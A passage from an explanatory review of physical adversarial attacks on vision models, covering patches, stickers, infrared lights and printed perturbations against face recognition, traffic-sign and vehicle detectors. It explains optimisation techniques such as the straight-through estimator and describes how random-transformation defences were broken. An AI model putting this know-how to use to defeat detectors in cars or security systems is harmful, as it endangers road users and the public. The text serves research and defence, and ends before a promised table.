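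Other methods restrict the patterns that the optimisation can produce. Camouflage clothing can use a Voronoi diagram, which divides a surface into cells around a set of points. The optimisation moves the points and chooses the colours, so the result always consists of camouflage-like patches. A generative network can also restrict the patterns. In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, one network generates eyeglass patterns and a second is trained to distinguish them from real designs. The first is trained to produce patterns that both pass as real to the second network and fool the face-recognition network. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes later patches that use large image generators to imitate natural textures.

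Attackers can also imitate things that people already ignore on public objects. Eykholt and colleagues' graffiti-shaped stickers are an early example. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) makes its changes to a traffic sign look like natural damage. *The Outline of Deception* instead places patches along the sign's edge, because drivers look mainly at the numbers and arrows in the middle.

A patch that shows a natural-looking image may still be noticed. A realistic picture of a dog, for example, may seem odd on the side of a car. *Distillation-Enhanced Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2025) argues that patches often stand out because their colours contrast with the surroundings, and that even natural-looking ones are not truly stealthy.

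### Asking people what looks real

In the 2018 eyeglass study, 301 people labelled frame designs as real or generated by an algorithm. Each person saw 15 real designs and 15 attack designs, all the same shape. The older method in the table is from 2016 and changes the colours directly.

| Frames | Marked as real |
|---|---|
| Real designs | 61% |
| Generator, digital attack | 49% |
| Generator, physical attack | 45% |
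| Generator, digital attack that also evades an attack detector | 43% |
| Generator, designs that work for many wearers | 38% |
| Older method, physical attack | 34% |
| Older method, digital attack | 31% |
| Older method, changes limited to 0.47 | 30% |

People marked the norm-limited frames as real about as often as the unlimited ones, so the limit did not make them look more real. Frames for harder attacks generally looked less real, although the difference between the generator's digital and physical frames could be due to chance. Participants judged flat drawings of frames and knew that some were artificial, so their answers are weak evidence of whether someone would notice a colleague wearing a pair.

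Recent studies measure different things, so their scores are not comparable. *IAP* (2025) tests whether people can find a patch. Its 28 participants, who all had a background in machine learning, looked at pairs of clean and altered pictures and could also answer that both looked clean. They correctly picked out the altered picture for 4.2% of *IAP*'s patches, against 94.5% for an earlier method. This is a demanding test for a patch because participants could compare it with a clean copy, which a passer-by does not have. But the pictures were digital, so the result does not show that patches this faint would survive printing.

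*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests plausibility more directly by asking 121 people what sign each image showed and whether the image was likely to appear in daily life. It avoids asking whether a sign looked malicious, because that might have made people suspicious. The first question matters because an image counts as an attack only if the model classifies it differently from how people do. When one earlier method's images included the word "STOP", 68% of participants identified them as stop signs, which suggests that people rely heavily on the text.

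*Adversarial Wear and Tear* asked 32 people to judge how natural its signs looked, without telling them which method had produced each image. Its damaged signs scored close to real ones. Just over half the participants had a background in computer vision, so the group may have been better than most drivers at spotting artificial images.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* counts a patch as realistic if at least eight of ten people think it blends into the scene. With only ten judges, a patch that four in five people would accept still fails about a third of the time by chance. A patch can also pass when two of the ten notice something wrong, and in a busy street one suspicious person may be enough to expose the attack.

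*SCOOTER* (2025) tries to make such studies more reliable. Participants rate how confident they are that an image has been modified on a five-point scale, which gives more information than a yes or no. Everyone rates both real and adversarial images, so the ratings of real images show how often people wrongly suspect a change. *SCOOTER* also uses six obvious items as attention checks and excludes anyone who fails two.

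Software can compare far more patches than people can. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), an attack on robot-control models, places eight patches from each method in the same ten scenes. It measures the average LAB colour difference between neighbouring pixels across the patch's border, and total variation inside the patch. Low scores mean the border and texture are smooth, but the patch can still be an object that doesn't belong in the scene. Guo and colleagues list other common measures, including structural similarity and LPIPS, which compares images through the features of a neural network. These measure how close an altered image is to a reference, not how plausible it is.

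### What inconspicuousness costs

Wei, Tang and colleagues say that existing attacks usually compromise on at least one of effectiveness, stealth and robustness, which they call a "trilemma". Guo and colleagues likewise say that stronger perturbations tend to succeed more often but are easier to see.

In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, stronger simulated damage raised the attack success rate but lowered structural similarity to the clean sign. This did not necessarily make the sign less plausible, because badly weathered signs are common even though they look very different from new ones.

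In the eyeglass experiments, one of the three wearers could not evade one of the networks in any photograph with the standard frames. Sharif and colleagues suspected that the network associated glasses with him, since he was the only person in its training set who wore them. Larger frames, covering 10% of the image, let him evade it in 80% of photographs but were more conspicuous.

How conspicuous an attack has to be also depends on the method. In the 2018 follow-up, the generator's printed eyeglass frames looked more real than the older method's and evaded recognition more often, in 97% of video frames against 67%. Impersonation rose from 31% to 70%. Only three people wore the frames, and the newer attack also aligned them better with the wearer's head, so the generator may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the older method left room to make the frames both less conspicuous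 and more effective.

Making an attack look natural may weaken it more from some viewpoints than from others. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) constrains a camouflage pattern for cars to look natural. The pattern remained effective overall but became weaker at certain viewing angles, which an average success rate can hide.

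## Can a physical perturbation still be too faint to notice?

Most attacks that dropped the small-norm limit had to work with equipment and in conditions that the attacker could not predict. An attacker who can test each version of a pattern on one known printer and camera may need a much smaller change. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues challenge the usual view that physical perturbations have to be large. They argue that the standard remedies (colour penalties, averaging over random distortions, and neural networks that imitate the printer) make perturbations larger, and they use real photographs instead.

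### The straight-through estimator

Let z = x + d be the altered file and h(z) = C(P(z)) the recaptured image. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the file is

Jᵀg,

where g is the gradient with respect to the recaptured image, and J is a matrix of how much each number in the recaptured image changes when each number in the file changes. An attacker who has the model and a photograph can compute g. The obstacle is J, because software cannot differentiate a real printer. Measuring J one value at a time for a colour picture of 300 by 300 pixels would take 270,000 printouts.

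The straight-through estimator uses the real distortion to compute the loss but treats J as the identity matrix when computing the gradient. At each step, the attacker prints the current file, photographs it, crops the photograph and runs the model on it. The attacker then applies g to the file, as though each pixel of the photograph were the matching pixel of the file. In software, this means giving the model

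z + k, where k = h(z) − z is held constant.

The sum equals h(z), so the loss is computed on the real photograph, but the gradient passes straight through to z. Researchers had already used this technique, called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, to break digital defences that filter images before classification.

The estimator suits attacks that use only the gradient's sign. Suppose printing and photographing halve the contrast at one pixel and reduce it by a fifth at another. The true gradients are then 0.5 and 0.8 times the estimated ones. The estimates are too large in magnitude, but their signs are correct, so a gradient-sign attack takes the same step as it would with the true gradients.

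The sign is sure to be accurate only if each pixel of the file affects just the matching pixel of the photograph, though Xu and colleagues conclude that it is always accurate. Suppose g is +1 at one pixel, −3 at its right-hand neighbour and 0 at its left-hand one. If blur leaves half of any change in place and moves a quarter to each side, the true gradient for the middle pixel is ½ × 1 + ¼ × (−3) = −0.25, so the estimator brightens a pixel that the attacker should darken. Misalignment is worse because it assigns every gradient to the wrong pixel.

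Unlike Expectation over Transformation, the method doesn't need a list of likely distortions. But each optimisation step needs a new print and a new photograph, and the pattern is tuned to one set of equipment. Biton and colleagues also optimise on real equipment, but their projected patches are plainly visible.

### Six pictures on paper

Xu and colleagues repeated Kurakin's print-and-photograph experiment with newer equipment. They printed six ImageNet pictures on a page with a colour laser printer and photographed the page with a hand-held iPhone 13 Pro. Software used markers on the page to straighten and crop each picture for a ResNet-50 classifier. They tested two untargeted attacks, a one-step attack and an iterative attack with twelve steps of size 1/255.

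The experiment used 113 printouts, one of them clean. The other 112 covered four bounds, each with and without the estimator, and each of these eight combinations included a random starting pattern, the twelve iterative steps and the one-step attack. The table shows how many of the six pictures the model classified correctly. The model classified five of the six clean pictures correctly, both as files and on paper.

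| Attack | ε | Ordinary, file | Ordinary, printed | With estimator, file | With estimator, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One-step | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| One-step | 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| One-step | 16 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Iterative | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Iterative | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Iterative | 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Iterative | 16 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The model correctly classified five of the clean prints. At a bound of 4, it correctly classified three prints after the ordinary attack and none after the iterative attack with the estimator. The paper says that printing destroyed the ordinary perturbations, but these results show that they lost only part of their effect.

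A difference of three pictures to none, out of six, is weak evidence on its own (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.18). The results at bounds of 8 and 16 point the same way, but they come from the same six pictures. The estimator's iterative perturbations provide stronger evidence, because they worked better on paper than in the file. At a bound of 2, the model correctly classified five of the altered files but only two of their photographs. The optimisation seems to have adapted the patterns to this printer and phone, and Xu and colleagues did not test them with any others.

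Each result also comes from a single, roughly frontal photograph. The iterative attack includes some variation in camera position, because it makes each update from one hand-held photograph and tests it on the next. A pattern that depended on one exact phone position would probably have failed. But this variation is tiny compared with the change in viewpoint when someone walks past a poster.

Even with the estimator, printing made the attack harder. The ordinary iterative attack needed at most two steps to make the model misclassify all six files, while the attack with the estimator needed five on paper, at a bound of 16. The loss also stayed far below its digital level. Xu and colleagues suggest two causes. Some crops were slightly misaligned and included a white edge, which breaks the estimator's assumption that pixels match. Printing and photographing also narrow the range of pixel values,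 which leaves the attacker less room. They treat bounds of up to 16 as imperceptible but did not test this on viewers.

### A faint patch in a simulator

Xu and colleagues then confined the perturbation to a rectangular patch in the CARLA driving simulator. The patch started as a picture of street art, and the attack could change each pixel only slightly. CARLA's graphics engine computes light, weather and nearby objects but provides no gradient, so they computed the loss from the engine's real output and the gradient from a simple perspective transformation, which only has to put each patch pixel in the right place.

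The target was a Faster R-CNN detector trained to find vehicles and pedestrians. The table gives its average precision over 20 scenes. A detection counts as correct if the area its box shares with the true box is at least 50% of the two boxes' combined area.

| Patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Unaltered street art | 43.29% |
| With estimator, ε = 2 | 33.20% |
| With estimator, ε = 4 | 17.12% |
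| With estimator, ε = 8 | 4.22% |
| With estimator, no bound | 0.00% |
| Without estimator, no bound | 38.73% |

At a bound of 8, false detections of objects in the background rose from 15 to 110, and missed objects rose from 306 to 436. The patch therefore affected the detector's output well beyond its borders.

An unlimited patch optimised without the estimator did less damage than a patch optimised with it under a bound of 2. In this test, the accuracy of the simulated view mattered more than the size of the change. But the unlimited patch was a weak comparison because it was not optimised for the engine's lighting or for any random distortions. The test also used no printer or physical camera, and only one still image of each scene. Xu and colleagues propose adding Expectation over Transformation to withstand changing surroundings, which may again require larger perturbations.

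### What a scanner preserves

Two studies of ballot images used much larger samples and a more tightly controlled channel. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) printed images of blank ballot bubbles with L-infinity perturbations and scanned them. Their laser printer placed 1,200 dots per inch and their scanner recorded 200 pixels per inch, so each image pixel covered exactly 6 by 6 printer dots, a whole-number ratio they chose to avoid fractional scaling.

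When a printer uses up to 36 black dots to make the grey of each pixel, each dot changes the grey by about 7 levels out of 255. A perturbation of 4 levels is therefore smaller than the change from one dot, and a perturbation of 16 levels equals about two dots. These figures are approximate, because toner spreads and the software may arrange dots across several pixels.

Before the images were printed, perturbations of size 16 made all six models misclassify all 500 blank bubbles. The table shows the share of these bubbles each model classified correctly after printing and scanning.

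| Model | No perturbation | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 84.8% | 22.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small convolutional network | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-20 | 99.4% | 98.4% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 80.4% |
| Twins (transformer) | 100% | 84.2% | 84.4% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT (transformer) | 100% | 97.4% | 13.6% | 0% | 0% |

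The same channel eliminated the attack's effect on some models and barely reduced it on others. How vulnerable a model was to the digital file did not predict how vulnerable it was to the printed version. The result for Twins hardly changes between perturbation strengths of 8 and 64, so strength probably does not explain those errors.

Mahmood and colleagues judged perturbations imperceptible up to 8 on a screen and up to 16 on paper. Printing seems to hide some of the pattern from both people and the model.

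The 144,000 printed examples in the follow-up by Kamal and colleagues cover every combination of six attacks, six sizes and four models, with 1,000 images for each. The table shows the share of examples classified correctly before and after printing for the three strongest attacks, at the bounds used in the main comparison.

| Model | Clean, printed | L-infinity, file → print | L1, file → print | L2, file → print |
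|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.7% | 50.0% → 58.3% | 50.0% → 60.3% | 50.0% → 55.2% |
| VGG-16 | 97.2% | 0% → 100% | 50.0% → 70.8% | 0% → 94.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 97.6% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 97.1% | 0% → 98.9% |
| CaiT | 99.4% | 50.0% → 54.0% | 49.9% → 50.1% | 49.8% → 50.3% |

Half the images showed blank bubbles and half showed filled ones. A score of 50% usually means that the model misclassified every blank bubble and no filled ones, so the printed attacks on CaiT worked on nearly all the blank bubbles.

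The L2 and L-infinity attacks were strongest on the digital files. On the printed images, L1 was strongest against every model except the support vector machine, where L2 was strongest. On CaiT, L1 beat L2 by only two images in a thousand.

The L1 attack may have succeeded on VGG-16 because it can concentrate its change in a few pixels. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, its bound of 20 lets an attacker turn 20 white pixels completely black, while the L-infinity bound of 16/255 limits the change at any pixel to about 6%. A laser printer can reproduce a dark speck more reliably than a faint grey, but Kamal and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their L0 attack doesn't test it either, because it changed only one pixel.

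One study tested whether an attack works better when the printer reproduces its noise more faithfully. For each attack, it compared the digital perturbation with the one recovered from a scan of the print.

| Attack | Root mean square error (0 to 1 scale) | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.062 | 0.442 |
| L1 | 0.069 | 0.415 |
| L2 | 0.058 | 0.474 |
| L0 | 0.054 | 0.481 |

L0 had the lowest error and the highest similarity but almost no effect on any model. L1 scored worse than L-infinity on both measures but was more effective against three of the four models. A third measure, which compares the distributions of values, did not predict success either. These measures weight all pixels equally, while a classifier depends much more on some pixels than on others. A one-pixel perturbation is also easy to reproduce closely, since almost all of it is zero.

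The claim that these patterns were too faint to notice needs qualifying. Kamal and colleagues set each bound at the level their six experts chose most often across all four models. For CaiT alone, the experts chose L1 levels between 2 and 4, while the main comparison used 20. They chose L-infinity levels of 4 or 8, while the comparison used 16. The L2 evidence is better, because the comparison used a level of 2 and four of the six experts chose that level or higher for CaiT.

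Both studies computed their perturbations without modelling the printer, the scanner or the denoising network that cleaned each scan. An attack that put real scans in the optimisation loop, as Xu and colleagues did with photographs, might preserve more.

### Controlled and open channels

The L-infinity perturbations survived on CaiT even though the average printing error, 0.062, was about as large as the biggest change the attack could make to any pixel. A linear model shows how this is possible. Suppose 2,000 pixels each have a weight of +1 or −1, and the attacker moves every pixel by 16 in the direction that raises the score, for a total increase of 32,000. Independent random printing errors with a standard deviation of 16 partly cancel, so they typically change the score by only 16 × √2,000, or about 716, which is about 2% of the attacker's effect.

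A faint perturbation works only while each pixel stays in place. A scanner holds the paper at a fixed distance and supplies its own light. Software then corrects the stretching caused by the page's movement, aligns the scan with a reference page, adjusts the tones and cuts out each bubble at known coordinates. These steps help the classifier read ordinary marks, but they also return the perturbation to the position the attacker designed it for. Even so, printing and scanning can remove a faint pattern completely, as VGG-16's recovery shows.

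In an open scene, the geometry changes too. On the 300-pixel sign from the camera example, a fine random pattern of 4 levels would shrink to about a third of a level at 30 m, which is too small a step for an 8-bit image to record. A coarser pattern would survive better, but it would still have to work as distance, angle and lighting change. Xu and colleagues' setup lies between the two cases. The phone was hand-held, but the software straightened the picture using markers on the page, which a road sign doesn't have.

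*IAP*, whose digital patches were very hard for people to find, also tested printed patches. It printed untargeted patches for five kinds of object and photographed each object from five viewpoints, with an average success rate of 70%. However, the printed patches started from a picture of a sticker instead of from the surface underneath, so the test shows that the method can make a working sticker but not that an almost invisible patch survives in an open scene.

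### Light that cameras register and people do not

A pattern can also escape notice because eyes and cameras respond to different light. People can see light up to a wavelength of about 760 nanometres, while ordinary camera sensors also detect near-infrared light up to about 1,000. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues placed a rotating bar of near-infrared lights in front of traffic signs. The bar turns too fast for people to follow, so the sign remains visible behind it. If the camera's exposure lasts at least one full turn, the lights form a complete disc or pattern in the image.

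With a 30 cm disc over a stop sign, ResNet-50 misclassified every frame at 5, 10, 15 and 20 m. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, misclassified 40.7% of frames at 5 m and all of them at the longer distances. With the lights off and the bar still turning, both models classified every frame correctly, so the hardware itself did not cause the errors. Moving the disc to partly cover the letter S reduced ResNet-50's errors to 1.5% of frames at 5 m, but the model still misclassified every frame at 20 m.

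The infrared attack is hidden only from people at the scene. In the recaptured image, the lights appear as a bright, saturated area with a magenta tint that anyone looking at the picture would notice. A norm-bounded perturbation, by contrast, is meant to be faint in the image file as well. Because the infrared perturbation is large in the image the model receives, the attack fits the view that physical perturbations need to be strong.

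It also depends on the camera detecting near-infrared light that the eye can't see. When Kühr and colleagues put a near-infrared cutoff filter on the same camera, the pattern disappeared and both models classified every image correctly. Daylight also limits the attack, because exposures become too short to record a full turn. An exposure of a thousandth of a second would require a thousand turns per second.

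Other attacks rely on timing to go unnoticed. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) lists projections too brief for people to notice and lighting whose flicker only a camera records. Many cameras read an image row by row, so a lamp that flickers too fast for the eye to see can leave visible stripes across the picture. The same paper lists attacks that interfere with the camera through ultrasound or electromagnetic signals, which need no visible pattern in the scene.

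## Do the distortions protect deployed systems?

Distortion weakens most attacks in open scenes. Some researchers conclude that it protects real systems, as Lu and colleagues argued about self-driving cars in 2017. Authors who propose attacks often conclude instead that distortion is the main problem an attacker has to solve. Either could be true without the other. An attacker who solves the problem once may be able to reuse the solution, and a pattern that survives distortion may still fail because the attacker doesn't know the model or because the system combines many frames.

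### Patches seen from the air

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, the 2026 study, compares patches that hide vehicles from YOLOv3 in overhead pictures. A roof patch is a sheet about 119 by 84 cm. A ground patch is made of strips 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, laid along two or three sides of the vehicle. The study measures how far each patch lowers objectness, the detector's confidence that a box contains an object, and uses same-sized random patterns as controls. The table gives its digital results.

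| Patch | Fall in objectness, optimised | Fall in objectness, random | Average precision, optimised | Average precision, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof | 72.6% | 29.1% | 6.0% | 20.0% |
| Ground, three sides | 85.5% | 20.7% | 7.5% | 27.3% |
| Ground, two sides | 67.4% | 15.7% | 10.9% | 39.7% |

The study attributes the loss of average precision mainly to the optimised patterns, but its own control contradicts this for the roof patch. A random roof patch lowers average precision from 56.2% with no patch to 20.0%, which is 72% of the drop that the optimised one causes.

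The choice of measure also affects the study's conclusion that simulating weather does not help. The study bases this on the finding that patches optimised under simulated rain, fog and snow lowered objectness less than the others. But these patches left the detector with lower average precision in all six comparisons.

The paper's physical measurements are credited in its table to an earlier study, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), and all eleven figures match. That team printed patches on coated paper, fitted them to three cars, and filmed the cars from about 40 m above a side street and 60 m above a car park. The next table compares their digital and physical results, with one physical figure for each combination of car and conditions.

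| Scene and patch | Fall in objectness, digital | Fall in objectness, physical |
|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof | 71% | 66% to 80% (six combinations) |
| Side street, ground | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Car park, roof | 88% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

The two columns use slightly different averages, but the contrast is clear. Roof patches on the side street lost nothing in the physical test, while ground patches lost between a third and two-thirds of their effect. As a result, ground patches worked better on the computer but worse outdoors. The 2026 study suggests that a roof patch stays aligned with the car as it moves, while a ground patch depends on exact placement and an unobstructed view. This is plausible, though the team tested ground patches on only two cars, both parked in sunlight.

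Du and colleagues tested the patched cars against bare ones, not against cars with printed random patterns. In their digital car-park test, a random roof patch lowered objectness by 51%, twice the 25% fall they measured with the printed optimised patch on the real white car there. Their results therefore don't show that the optimised pattern had more effect on that car than any large sheet of paper would have had.

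### One patch from many viewpoints

*AdvScene*, a 2026 method, measures where in a real scene a finished patch keeps working. It reconstructs the scene from photographs with 3D Gaussian splatting, attaches the patch to the reconstructed object, and renders the result from other positions. To check the renderings, the researchers printed patches for seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, took about 305 photographs per scene, and rendered each scene from the same camera positions. For comparison, they also warped a flat picture of the patch and pasted it onto a rendering of the clean scene, as simple simulations do.

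Each patch aimed at a chosen wrong class on a classifier that the attacker knew fully. The table shows how often it succeeded.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | Reconstruction | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
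| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

At close range and steep angles, the overlay predicts success in three out of five photographs, but the printed patch almost never worked. An attacker or defender who relied on overlays would badly misjudge the threat there. The overall averages obscure this error because they differ by only 6.5 points. They also make the reconstruction look more accurate than it is, since its 99.3% "consistency" compares only the two averages. Beyond 3 m, the reconstruction overestimates success by 15 to 17 points.

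A steep angle does not always stop a patch. The highest rate for photographs in the table, 66.9%, comes from steep angles at 1 to 3 m. The mix of photographed objects may differ between rows, which would make the rows hard to compare.

The researchers then rendered 2,457 views of each of 87 other scenes, 28 of them from driving recordings. The attack succeeded most often near the viewpoint for which they had optimised the patch, and less often as the camera moved away. On roads, the success rate fell faster in one direction than the other, because a car always sees a roadside sign from the same side. Larger patches worked more often but failed from similar positions.

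In the same renderings, patches optimised without Expectation over Transformation (EOT) hardly worked away from the original viewpoint. Adding only geometric changes, such as rotation and perspective, gave almost all of EOT's benefit across viewing angles. Adding only blur, noise and compression gave almost none, and the weight on printable colours made little difference. *AdvScene* concludes that viewing geometry matters most. That is consistent with the photographs, but the renderings involved no printer or real camera, so they could not show the benefit of making a patch robust to either. *AdvScene* also optimised every patch from a single starting view, so the patches had more effectiveness to lose when the view changed than patches optimised over many photographs would.

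### Traffic signs and production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs and a real car. A single success doesn't show how common the weakness is. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025) tested four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years.

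They chose three published attacks that aim to make a system miss a sign: Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), from Eykholt and colleagues, and two later sticker attacks, SIB and FTE. They rebuilt the attacks because none of the original teams had released code, and confirmed that the new versions worked about as well as the originals or better. The cars' own models are secret, so they computed each pattern on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN.

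Two of the cars read stop signs and three read speed-limit signs. These five pairings of car and sign, tested with three attacks and two detectors, gave 30 combinations. The researchers drove towards each sign three times at 5 mph, in sunlight of 25,000 to 30,000 lux. The cars recognised every clean sign. Twenty-eight combinations failed on all three runs, and the other two, both stop-sign attacks on the same car, succeeded on all three. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unknown models. FTE never worked, although its paper had reported success against an unnamed commercial car.

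Wang and colleagues write that they cannot calculate significance for a single combination because its three results are identical. An exact binomial bound doesn't require variation, but three failures in three runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, so a single combination is weak evidence. The 30 combinations together are much stronger evidence. If they count as independent trials, two successes in 30 give a 95% interval of about 1% to 22%, far below 51.6%.

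The researchers also estimate that their tests represent at least a third of the traffic-sign systems sold in the United States in 2023. The figure includes every car sold by the five brands that the four models could have come from, as though each brand used the same system in all its cars.

These tests are the best evidence that current products resist published attacks better than research models do. They do not show that distortion is the reason, because the cars also ran unknown models and software.

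### What happened to random distortion as a defence

Printers and cameras distort patterns as a side effect of making pictures for people, and an attacker can often measure these distortions or average over them. From 2017 onwards, researchers tried deliberately adding random distortions to digital images as a potentially stronger defence.

One such defence randomly enlarged each picture from 299 pixels to as many as 330, then padded it at random to 331. Under its developers' strongest attack, the classifier was still correct on 32.8% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly. The developers considered an attack over the full range of random choices computationally impossible. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used EOT to run that attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it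 worked under all ten random draws.

They also broke a set of defences that cropped pictures, compressed them as JPEG files, reduced their colour depth or rebuilt them from clean fragments. Accuracy fell to zero even with the strongest defence, which had kept it above 60%. EOT alone was enough to break random cropping. JPEG compression and colour-depth reduction have no useful gradient, so for those they used the straight-through estimator. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) had reached the same result for models that label every pixel, where averaging the gradient over ten random transformations removed the defence's benefit.

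Later defences combined many more transformations. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner used 33 kinds, tuned their strengths to resist attack, and averaged the classifier's output over several random versions of each image. The table shows accuracy with 95% confidence intervals from ten runs. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 consists of tiny images.

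| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | Imagenette, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% ± 0.54 | 89.04% ± 0.34 |
| Ordinary EOT | 33.83% ± 0.44 | 70.79% ± 0.53 |
| Improved attack | 29.91% ± 0.35 | 6.34% ± 0.35 |

On Imagenette, a defence that randomly transforms the input seemed to work until researchers improved the attack's loss function and optimiser. Random transformations make each gradient estimate noisy, and ordinary expectation over transformation (EOT) performed poorly with that noise. Similarly, when a study reports that printing stopped an attack, the attack may have been weak.

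Their work also suggests that attackers who train a network to imitate a printer or camera can do worse with a poor imitation than with none. Against an earlier defence of this kind, an attack that took its gradients mostly from learned imitations of the transformations left accuracy at 52%. Treating every transformation as the identity left it at 36%, and using exact gradients wherever they existed left it at 25%.

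The comparison with physical attacks has limits. The digital attackers knew the full list of transformations and could alter every pixel of the file, while someone with a sticker may know neither the camera nor its position. However, a sticker can change colours by any amount, while the digital attackers had to stay within a small ε. Accidental distortion is best understood as a difficulty that attackers can reduce. It would protect a system reliably only if no permitted pattern worked under the system's operating conditions, and nobody has shown that for ordinary cameras.

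### What a defender can learn from the survivors

Patterns that survive in open scenes tend to be bold, coarse and tolerant of changes in viewpoint. A defender can therefore test and train on such patterns, in places where an attacker could put them. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* recommends this and also suggests looking for unusual patches on vehicles and inconsistent detections between frames, but tests none of these ideas. It cites a 2025 benchmark by Zheng, Sun and colleagues, which found that how accurately a defense locates patches may not predict how well it protects the detector.

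Combining random transformations with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked pictures, has had mixed results. Sitawarin and colleagues found the combination ineffective on Imagenette because their attack was too weak to produce useful training examples. The combination worked better on CIFAR-10, but still not as well as adversarial training alone.

Maps of where a patch works could help a defender place cameras. In the *AdvScene* renderings, the same patch affected two detectors differently as the viewpoint changed, so a second camera or a second model might detect what the first misses. *AdvScene* did not test such a combination as a defence.

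Some deliberate changes to the camera can stop attacks. For example, a filter defeated Kühr and colleagues' near-infrared attack by blocking light the system did not need. Blurring or compressing the whole picture is less selective and can help an attacker, as Wei and colleagues found with JPEG compression. A defender has to test any such filter against patterns designed to survive it.

### Models the attacker has never seen

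Liu and colleagues, who optimise car camouflage through a renderer, call transfer between models "the most critical hurdle" to practical use. Jan and colleagues' results with printed pictures support this view.

Their attack optimises one pattern against four detectors at once. The detectors' gradients often point in opposing directions for the same part of the texture, so simply adding them cancels much of the signal, as happens with the gradients of a shifted image. The researchers select detectors with dissimilar gradients to cover more kinds of model. They then adjust the gradients within each block of 16 by 16 texture pixels so that these no longer oppose one another. The table shows how often the pattern pushed a detector's confidence below 50%.

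| Detectors | Simulator | 1:18 model car |
|---|---|---|
| The four used in the optimisation | 76.81% | 65.71% |
| Unseen convolutional networks | 82.08% | 72.76% |
| Unseen transformers | 79.99% | 70.63% |

By these figures, attacks no longer lose effectiveness on average when transferred between public detectors, but they still lose 9 to 11 points when moved from the simulator to a model car. The first result is partly a selection effect, because the four known detectors may be harder to fool. Liu and colleagues attribute the second mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes.

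Their simulator tests also suggest that both difficulties still matter. Success on unseen convolutional networks fell from 82.08% to 68.75% without the part of the loss that disrupts features shared between models, and to 67.90% without the smoothness penalty, which they included to help the pattern withstand physical viewing.

Attacks designed on public models may transfer much less well to commercial models than to other public ones, which often share training data and design. Wang and colleagues also tested their printed signs outdoors with their own equipment, from 0 to 30 m. The signs went undetected in an average of 63.8% of frames on the models for which the attacks were designed, and 39.1% on six other public models. The signs achieved the 63.8% rate despite printing, daylight and a camera, so those distortions alone cannot explain why so few attacks worked on the cars. They may still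 have contributed, since a car's built-in camera processes images in its own way.

### A car that remembers

A car combines information across frames. Wang and colleagues parked each car in front of a clean sign, showed the sign for one or three seconds, and hid it for up to a minute. They then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there, and cleared it only after passing its position. This memory makes it harder for an attacker to hide a sign than the majority vote over frames that Lu and colleagues had proposed, because the car needs only one clear view of the sign.

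Suppose a car sees a sign over a distance d, travels at speed v and needs a time t to memorise it. The approach then contains m = d/(vt) chances to do so. If fⱼ is the chance that an attack hides the sign during stretch j, and gⱼ the chance that a fake sign registers there, then

chance of hiding a real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

chance of planting a fake one = 1 − (1 − g₁)(1 − g₂)…(1 − gₘ).

With five stretches and the same rate in each, the two attacks have very different prospects.

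| Success in each stretch | Real sign hidden throughout | Fake sign registers at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 67.2% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 90% | 59.0% | 99.999% |

The researchers applied a version of this calculation to their outdoor measurements, averaging over three speeds and a range of values for t. The last column of the next table gives the results from the real cars.

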